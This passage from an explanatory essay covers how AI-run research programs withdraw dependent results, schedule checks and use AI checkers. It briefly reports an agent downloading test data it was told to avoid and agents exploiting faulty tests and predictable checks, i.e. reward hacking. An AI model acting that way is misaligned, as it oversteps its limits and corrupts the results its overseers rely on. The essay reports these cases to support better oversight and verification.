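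- **Now false.** Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed in 2010 that a faster method for shortest routes exists if and only if there is one for finding three connected points whose links have a negative total length. The n³ limit for that problem has therefore fallen too.
- **No longer supported.** Gajentaan and Overmars showed in 1995 that a fast test for whether three of n points lie on a line would give a fast method for 3SUM. The argument does not run in the other direction, so the n² limit for points on a line may still be true.
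- **Still supported.** Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu derived limits in 2015 that hold if at least one of three hypotheses is true. The third, about how fast a computer can test logical formulas, was not part of the refutation.

The last group is an example of de Kleer's labelling done by hand. The label had three separate sets of assumptions, each enough to support the conclusion. Two sets have failed, but the conclusion still follows from the third. Some of the lost lower bounds can also be repaired. If 3SUM needs n^1.9 steps, the 1995 argument gives the same bound for the points-on-a-line problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, by contrast, removed that condition from every theorem that had assumed it.

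This worked because everyone knew the hypotheses were unproved, and so wrote them down. A record can include only assumptions that someone has noticed, so nobody in the chatbot program would have written "if the scorer reads whole answers, method A works better".

### Withdrawal in agents' memories

In 2026 several research groups adapted truth maintenance to language-model agents. An agent usually sees only the few stored notes that a search returns for its current task. If a user mentions that a dataset has been withdrawn, and a month later asks the agent to publish a paper based on that dataset, the search may return only the note "this paper passed its checks".

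*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* describes a test of this situation and a remedy called Tether. The test used 60 long simulated histories about software, manufacturing and research, in which datasets, protocols, analyses and papers depend on one another. Each failure notice named only the item that had failed. When the agent reaches a verdict, Tether records which versions that verdict depends on. Before the agent reads a stored "passed" verdict, Tether follows the links through the whole memory and changes the verdict to "unsettled" if anything the verdict depends on has failed or has a newer version.

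| Links between the failure and the item | Failing items published, ordinary memory | Failing items published, Tether |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the item itself failed) | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 3 or more | 71% | 0.3% |

Agents with Tether made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Marking every earlier verdict as unsettled after any failure was just as safe for downstream items, but took 32% more checks than Tether. An agent without Tether that was shown the whole memory still published 25% of the items whose failure was upstream. Having ordinary code follow the links also worked better than showing agents the notes about a verdict's premises and letting them draw their own conclusions.

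*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way. A language model turns each message in a conversation into entries and links, and a conventional program then finds everything that depends on a withdrawn entry. In 64 test cases, following all the links found exactly the right set every time, while looking only one step away did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it was given only the relevant chain, and 61 when it was given a record of about 51,000 tokens. A language model can evidently trace links that are already recorded, but the program takes less than a millionth of a second and never misses a recorded link.

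Withdrawing outdated memories correctly doesn't always change the final answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, sort memories into four states: active, needing verification, only of historical interest, and superseded. Their system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, against 90% for the best alternative, but most of that gain came from a separate check for questions that assume something outdated. When they stopped passing changes on to the memories that depended on them, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, and the model usually saw five entries, nearly always including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself.

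The same experiment shows why agents should mark old results instead of overwriting them. A system that overwrote its memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. Without that history, a research program can't identify the decisions made while the faulty result was still accepted. But the old text shouldn't stay where agents read it as they work, since models tend to follow a wrong solution even when they can identify it as wrong.

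### Keeping what still has support

Experiment B survived in Doyle's system because it had two separate justifications. The two newer systems would still flag it, because Tether unsettles a verdict if any of its premises fails, and He and colleagues' program flags every entry with a path to the withdrawn one. The exception would be if an agent had stored the version of the result based on the hand count as a separate entry.

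Language models can make this mistake without any such system. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, trained small models to suspend planned actions when their support fails. Untrained models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. One trained model did far better on that measure, but it also withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had separate support. Other versions, trained with examples in which alternative support survives, made this error at most once. Abouzahra trained each version only once and changed several features of the examples together, so the cause is uncertain. The result is still a good reason to test agents on what they keep as well as on what they withdraw.

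Another approach is to accept fewer shaky results in the first place. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Before the agent accepts a claim, a model estimates how much later work would depend on it and how hard it would be to undo. If the risk is too high, the agent has to keep looking. If later evidence contradicts an accepted claim, the system withdraws it and whatever depends only on it. The share of accepted claims that later evidence overturned fell from 34% to 14%, averaged over three kinds of starting belief. The agents' reports also contained 3.6 percentage points more of the findings they should have reached. That gain is small, and even the best agent found only about 40% of those findings.

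### Links that nobody wrote down

All these systems can withdraw only what the recorded links lead to, and the evidence that agents record the right links is much weaker. Wang and colleagues supplied the links by hand. Abaskohi and colleagues had a model extract them but did not measure its accuracy. In Tether's main test, the agent recorded 99.8% of the links, but users had pasted documents stating each dependency into the same message that asked for the check.

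When the researchers moved the dependencies to a separate conversation, the share of links recorded fell to 84% if that conversation came before the check and 66% if it came after. The agents then published 9% and 22%, respectively, of the items with an upstream failure. Nearly all of these errors came from missing links. Agents published 40 of 81 failing items when a link was missing, but only 1 of 370 when the chain was complete. In every version of the test, someone stated each dependency explicitly, whereas research reports often leave dependencies for the reader to infer.

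The chain formula applies to links as well as to results. If 5% of links are missing, a single chain of ten links has a 40% chance of containing at least one gap. Research programs with long chains therefore need more complete records than those with short ones, although a second recorded route between two results can make up for a gap in the first.

The choice of model also matters. He et al. scored four models on classifying the messages in a short debugging conversation. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.91 out of 1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.59. When a weaker model wrote Tether's memory, agents published 30% of the items that had an upstream failure. About half of these were published because links were missing, and half because the model had never recorded the failure.

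An agent can instead look for the links when it needs them. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that leave a team and return after the others have changed the plan. When an agent returns, their method searches for changes that might undermine each of its memories, then judges whether each suspected change does. For example, if the team has changed its destination, an old train recommendation no longer applies, even if nobody has mentioned the train. On cases like this, TRACE was 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points more accurate than the best simple alternative, but used about 2.3 times as many tokens. It brought no consistent gain when the updates were explicit about what they replaced. In a smaller comparison, a system that worked out the consequences each time it stored something reached 81% accuracy against TRACE's 59%, but used four times as many tokens.

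When experiment A calls the scorer, the computer can log which version of which file it used, so agents don't have to infer every link from text. The 936 agents' ledger already linked reported numbers to files in this way. The links that need judgement are mostly between written conclusions, and for these it is safer to record too many than too few. When the researchers added 20% more links, all false, to Tether's memory, agents made more unnecessary checks but published no more failing items. When the researchers instead removed 20% of the true links, agents published 21% of the items that had an upstream failure.

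### Results that only steered the work

Even a complete record of premises would not reveal all the damage. Suppose the chatbot agents believe the faulty summary and spend the next month improving method A, measuring every new version with a different, accurate scorer. None of the new results uses the old result as a premise, so they are all sound and none needs to be withdrawn. But the program has run thirty experiments on the worse method and none on how to improve the better one.

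Abaskohi and colleagues measured a small version of this effect. They had GPT-4o list five competing answers to each research question, then started the research from either the most or the least plausible one. On one benchmark, an ordinary agent found 17.5% of the expected findings when it started from the most plausible answer and 12.9% when it started from the least plausible. Their system found 20.5% and 17.9%, so the worse start still reduced the findings, but by 2.6 percentage points instead of 4.6.

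A research program could record these influences with a second kind of link, "chosen because of", alongside "depends on". If the summary turned out to be wrong, agents would keep the experiments on method A but reconsider the decision to run them. DeepRewind does some of this: its graph includes plans and marks them as out of date when the claim behind them is withdrawn. In a long program, the record would also have to list the options that agents passed over, such as the approaches that one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents rejected early, so that later agents could return to them.

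## Choosing which intermediate results to verify

With a record of dependencies, agents know what to withdraw once somebody has found an error. Finding the error takes additional work, and an AI-run program produces far more results than people have time to review. The people who run it therefore have to choose which results to verify, since checking harmless ones leaves less time for damaging ones.

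### How often to check

Operators of large computers have faced a similar decision for decades. A calculation that runs for a month will probably crash at least once, so the software regularly saves its complete state and resumes from the latest save. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each crash.

Let C be the time one save takes, T the working time between saves, and μ the average time between crashes. Saving adds C/T to the cost of each hour of work. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average and destroys T/2 of work, which adds T/(2μ) per hour. The total,

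C/T + T/(2μ)

is smallest when its two parts are equal, at

T = √(2Cμ)

Engineers call this the *Young–Daly interval*, after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006. For a machine that crashes once a day and takes five minutes to save, the interval is two hours.

A wrong research result is more like a silent error in computing than a crash. A flipped bit in memory, for example, can change a number without stopping the machine. The calculation continues, and the next checkpoint saves the wrong number. To guard against silent errors, the work therefore has to be checked before each checkpoint is saved. If a check fails and nothing shows where the error began, all the work since the last checkpoint is suspect.

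In a research program, let n be the number of results between checks, e the chance that a result contains an own error, and C the cost of a check, measured in results. The check adds C/n to the cost of each result. A stretch of n results contains an error with probability of about en, and repeating the stretch costs n results, so errors add about en to the cost of each result. The total, C/n + en, changes with n at the rate −C/n² + e, which is zero at

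n = √(C/e)

If a check takes as much work as four results and the error rate is 2%, agents should check after about every 14 (√200) results.

This derivation leaves out the chance that the second attempt also fails. A stretch passes with probability (1 − e)^n, so agents need 1/(1 − e)^n attempts on average. The total work per verified result is therefore (1 + C/n)/(1 − e)^n, where 1 is the work of deriving a result once without checking it.

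| Results between checks | Cost per verified result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 7.8 |

The exact minimum is at 12 results, where the cost is only 0.4% lower than at 14. Because the interval depends on the square root of e, an estimate of the error rate that is four times too high or too low makes the interval half or twice as long as the best one, which raises the extra cost by only about a quarter. This tolerance is useful because few researchers know their program's error rate.

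If the check also shows which result is wrong, a dependency record lets agents redo only that result and those that depend on it. In a chain, that is on average half the results between checks. The Young–Daly formula then applies again, and the best interval is √(2C/e), or 20 results.

All these formulas assume that a check takes the same amount of work however many results it covers. That is roughly true if an agent recomputes the latest conclusion from the raw data by another method. But if an agent checks by reading each derivation, fourteen results take fourteen times as much work as one. Waiting then saves nothing, so agents should read each result's derivation before anyone uses the result.

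Returning to a checkpoint helps only if something changes afterwards. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a system that was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. The system downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. An audit agent, which answers questions about the stored record, traced the download to one round. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round five, blocked the web addresses, isolated the system files and restarted at round six. Without the new restrictions, the system could have downloaded the data again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

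### What to check first

A checking interval doesn't determine which results deserve a reviewer's time. A simple rule is to rank them by the harm that a check can be expected to prevent for each unit of cost:

priority = p × L × d / c

Here p is the chance that the result is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, d is the checker's recall for this kind of error, and c measures the resources the check uses. The simplest measure of L is the number of dependent results that would inherit the error.

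In this invented example, all three checks have the same recall, set to 100% for simplicity.

| Candidate | Chance of being wrong | Dependents | Hours to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough analysis | 20% | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Scorer | 1% | 200 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Dataset | 5% | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |

The rough analysis comes first because it is often wrong and quick to check, even though the fewest later results depend on it. The scorer comes before the dataset because each puts two later results at risk on average, but the scorer takes half as long to check.

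A reviewer can also use the priorities to decide when to stop. If each wrong dependent takes three hours to correct, a check saves more time than it takes when it prevents more than a third of a wrong dependent per hour. The first two checks meet that standard, but checking the dataset does not. Following the ranking can be a mistake when the reviewer has very little time. With five hours, a reviewer who starts with the rough analysis has too little time left for the scorer and prevents 0.6 wrong dependents. Checking only the scorer would prevent two.

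The formula includes recall because an easy check can be useless. Rerunning experiment A in the chatbot program is easy, but it cannot expose the scorer's fault, so its priority for that error is zero. Priorities also change after every check. Once a person has confirmed that the scorer works, every experiment that uses it is more likely to be right, so checking those experiments becomes less urgent.

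L should include future reuse. A newly stored result has no dependents, so a ranking by current dependents would put it last, even though an error is easiest to repair at that point. If agents first check a scorer after 200 experiments have used it, finding an error can still protect later experiments, but the agents have to rescore the first 200. A rough forecast of reuse is often enough, because nearly every experiment will use a scorer or a shared dataset, while few will use a single plot.

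Estimating p is harder. An agent could state how confident it is in each result, but if it put the chance of error in the rough analysis at 0.1% instead of 20%, the analysis would drop from first to last in the order of verification. Such an underestimate is likely when an error builds on earlier ones, since Chakrabarti's models gave more consistent answers on false claims that followed other false claims. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) conclude in *Verifying the Verifiers* that dedicated checkers' confidence scores are also too poorly calibrated for deciding when a person can skip the review.

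Past error rates for the same kind of result are a better starting point, if they are recent. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples in mathematics preprints. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had a central claim that needed reworking, compared with 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The second figure represents only two papers, but the fall is probably real, perhaps because many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. If so, the remaining errors are ones that an AI checker has already missed, and a second checker of the same kind will catch a smaller share of them.

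### Why some checks should be random

Checking only the highest-ranked results doesn't test whether the ranking is right. For example, if copied numbers go unchecked because they are presumed to be almost always correct, a 5% error rate among them would be missed. At that rate, a random sample of 60 copied numbers would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error, so if a sound check of the sample finds none, the true error rate is probably below 5%.

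Predictable checks also leave gaps that agents can exploit, because cheating will go unnoticed in any kind of result that always escapes inspection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of training in which a model earns rewards when an automatic checker accepts its answers. The harm from the checker's mistakes depended less on their number than on whether the model could find and reproduce them. Exploitable mistakes made training stall or collapse, while random ones mostly slowed it. Agents in a research program may not be in training, but Vaid's agents copied a method of passing a faulty test as soon as they saw it work.

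Random checks this sparse cannot stop errors from spreading, because in the cumulative knowledge process that takes far more checks. Their purpose is to measure p and find kinds of error that the ranking misses.

### How good the checkers are

AI checkers have improved so quickly that any fixed value of d soon goes out of date. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, economists at the University of Zurich, needed a checker for 1,000 AI-written papers on the effects of government policies. They drew up a classification of research errors called CRED and used it to build a benchmark of papers with planted errors. In September 2026 they reported these results for the best models:

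| Date | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Eighteen months earlier | About 30% |
| February 2026 | About 83% |
| July 2026 | 99% |

OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol achieved the record 99% recall on papers that each contained a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision separately on a different model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they selected it. An expert judged its findings.

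The price of checking has fallen even faster. The cheapest way to find half the errors cost about one-ninetieth of what it did a year earlier. A research program can therefore afford to run an AI checker on nearly everything, and the main limit becomes the time people need to decide which of its objections are right.

The organisation of the research record also affects recall. In November 2026, *DiscoveryAgent* reported a test with 50 claims from a completed project on classifying stars. The researchers altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better, then asked an audit agent to find the false ones. They repeated this with five different selections. With access to the stored code, logs and intermediate reports, the agent scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The same model scored 0.268 when it had only the list of claims.

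Auditors did worse with records from two other research systems. For one of these systems, all three auditors missed that the altered report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments. A program can therefore raise d for all its later checks by storing each claim with links to its evidence.

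The audit agent also helped human reviewers. Eight reviewers each had an hour to look for planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found 0.25 errors on average, while the four who also had the audit agent and the full record found 3.5. The difference is large, but the groups are tiny. By contrast, in an earlier study by the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues, people reproducing published research with help from older, general-purpose models found fewer major errors than those without it. Access to the full record may explain part of the contrast, although the models and tasks also differed.

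Both *DiscoveryAgent* tests measure only whether a report agrees with its record, so even a perfect score would not mean that the auditor can find a faulty scorer.

The tests also contain far more errors than most research would. If precision and recall were equal in the first test, the auditor wrongly rejected about 3.5% of the sound claims. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, if 30 of 1,000 claims were wrong, it would find 29 of the errors and wrongly reject 34 sound claims, so more than half of its objections would be mistaken.

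### False alarms in astrophysics

In November 2026, a post on X announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), written by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, objected that many of the errors were the AI's own. The audit had screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and found very little. The 872 claims came from a detailed check of 659 papers: the 200 most cited and 459 added in a later pass.

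Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of the claims. The first on the list was a 2015 paper's claim that its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The proposed correction relied too heavily on one method of calibrating the observations, which astronomers generally avoid using alone because of its known uncertainties. Torrey also co-wrote one of the papers that the audit cited as criticism of the claim.

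Torrey's examples show that an AI checker can label a disagreement about interpretation a "major error", and that settling the matter may take an expert in the exact subject. They are too few to establish how many of the 872 claims are wrong, particularly as Torrey chose papers he knew.

Mathematics is a more favourable case because a dispute over a step in a proof is usually easier to settle than one over how well a simulation matches the sky. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, including one he had co-written, and he confirmed all five. Five correct reports out of five are still compatible with a precision as low as 55%, and they do not measure how many mistakes the AI missed.

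Even accurate objections can overwhelm reviewers. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated workflow run on the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. At half an hour per article, one person would need about 43 working weeks to look at all the discrepancies, many of which may not affect a conclusion.

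*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, therefore treats every objection from a checker as a lead to investigate. Typical false alarms include differences in convention and demands for unnecessary generality. The guide warns that a claim that passes the checker has withstood only the attacks the checker tried. Asking the checker to supply a test a computer can run, as the guest editor did in the 936-agent experiment, would let a program settle some objections before they reach a person.

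The ranking rule can account for false alarms by adding to c the expected time spent resolving them. If a check takes one hour, raises a false alarm on 10% of sound results, and each false alarm takes an expert five hours to resolve, the check takes about an hour and a half per result on average. An AI check that needs almost no resources to run would still take about half an hour of expert time per result if it had the same false alarm rate.

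### Planted errors and natural ones

High recall on planted errors is useful only if a program's own errors are about as easy to find. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 real errors in 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The models did poorly. The benchmark used different papers and models from CRED's, so it does not show how well today's checkers would find such errors.

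Clearer evidence comes from agents that operate desktop software. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) classified the causes of 619 failures by six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Mistakes in planning or perception, such as using records from the wrong year, caused 57% of the failures. In an earlier dataset with planted errors, 71% of the causes were slips in execution, such as clicking in the wrong place. An execution slip is usually visible on the next screen, whereas the agents' own errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident.

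Hu and colleagues then had agents take over the faulty work without telling them that it contained an error. No agent noticed more than 44% of the errors. Agents told to audit the work would probably find more, but the result suggests that agents cannot be relied on to catch inherited mistakes while working on another task.

Research papers by AI also tend to contain many errors at once, and recall on CRED fell under that condition. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in The Economist that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 Zurich papers and raised an objection to every paper. Reviewers therefore cannot choose which papers to read first based only on whether the verifier objected. They need to know how serious each objection is and what depends on the disputed claim.

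Researchers can build a more realistic test from errors that agents made earlier in the same research program. For each error, they can restore the checkpoint from just before its discovery and see whether each checker finds it. They should also run the checkers on sound checkpoints to measure false alarms. The test will still overestimate recall, because it leaves out errors that nobody has found.

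### A policy for one program

In this example, a program produces 700 results a week, and two people have a combined 40 hours a week to verify them. An AI checker reads every result, but its approval alone does not count as verification. The hours and error rates below are invented.

| When to verify | What to verify | Reviewers' hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before reuse | About ten new scorers, shared datasets and definitions | 20 |
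| At checkpoints | Ordinary experiments and analyses, every 14 results | 8 |
| When it becomes important | Any other result that reaches a set trigger | 8 |
| At random | Twelve results that no other rule has selected | 4 |

Reviewers spend two hours checking each shared tool, dataset or definition before it is reused, because hundreds of results may soon depend on it. To check a scorer, they run it on cases with known answers and compare its count with their own. During the review, agents can draft experiments but cannot store any conclusion that uses the tool. If a theorem or program property has a formal proof, a computer checks the proof and the reviewers read only the statement.

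At each checkpoint, a different model recomputes the latest main conclusion from the raw data without using the original code. If 2% of results are wrong and each check takes as much work as producing four results, about 16 checks a week will fail, and reviewers spend half an hour on each failure. The check covers only results that the conclusion depends on, so agents keep the label "unverified" on everything else in the stretch. They also treat each repair as a new result. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker proposed correct fixes for only 76% of the mistakes it identified in published AI papers.

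Most plots, side analyses and failed attempts never matter, so reviewers check a result only once it becomes important. A result gets a full check when ten other results depend on it, when it conflicts with another result, or when it supports a decision outside the program. It also gets one when an agent wants to abandon a line of research because of it, since other results may never depend on a false null result.

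Twelve random checks a week make 60 after five weeks, enough to reveal most kinds of neglected error that affect 5% of these results. Reviewers use what they find to update the error rates in the ranking. If the rate for ordinary results is 8% instead of 2%, the interval between checkpoints should fall from 14 results to seven.

Under this policy, someone would read fifty complete answers before any agent used the chatbot program's scorer, and would find that the scorer had missed deceptive statements after the hundredth word. Experiments A and B would then start with a corrected scorer. The summary could wait for a checkpoint, but the safety conclusion would need a full check even if few other results depended on it, because the company would use it to decide on a release. If too many tools were waiting for review, the agents would have to slow down or work on something that did not need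 those tools.
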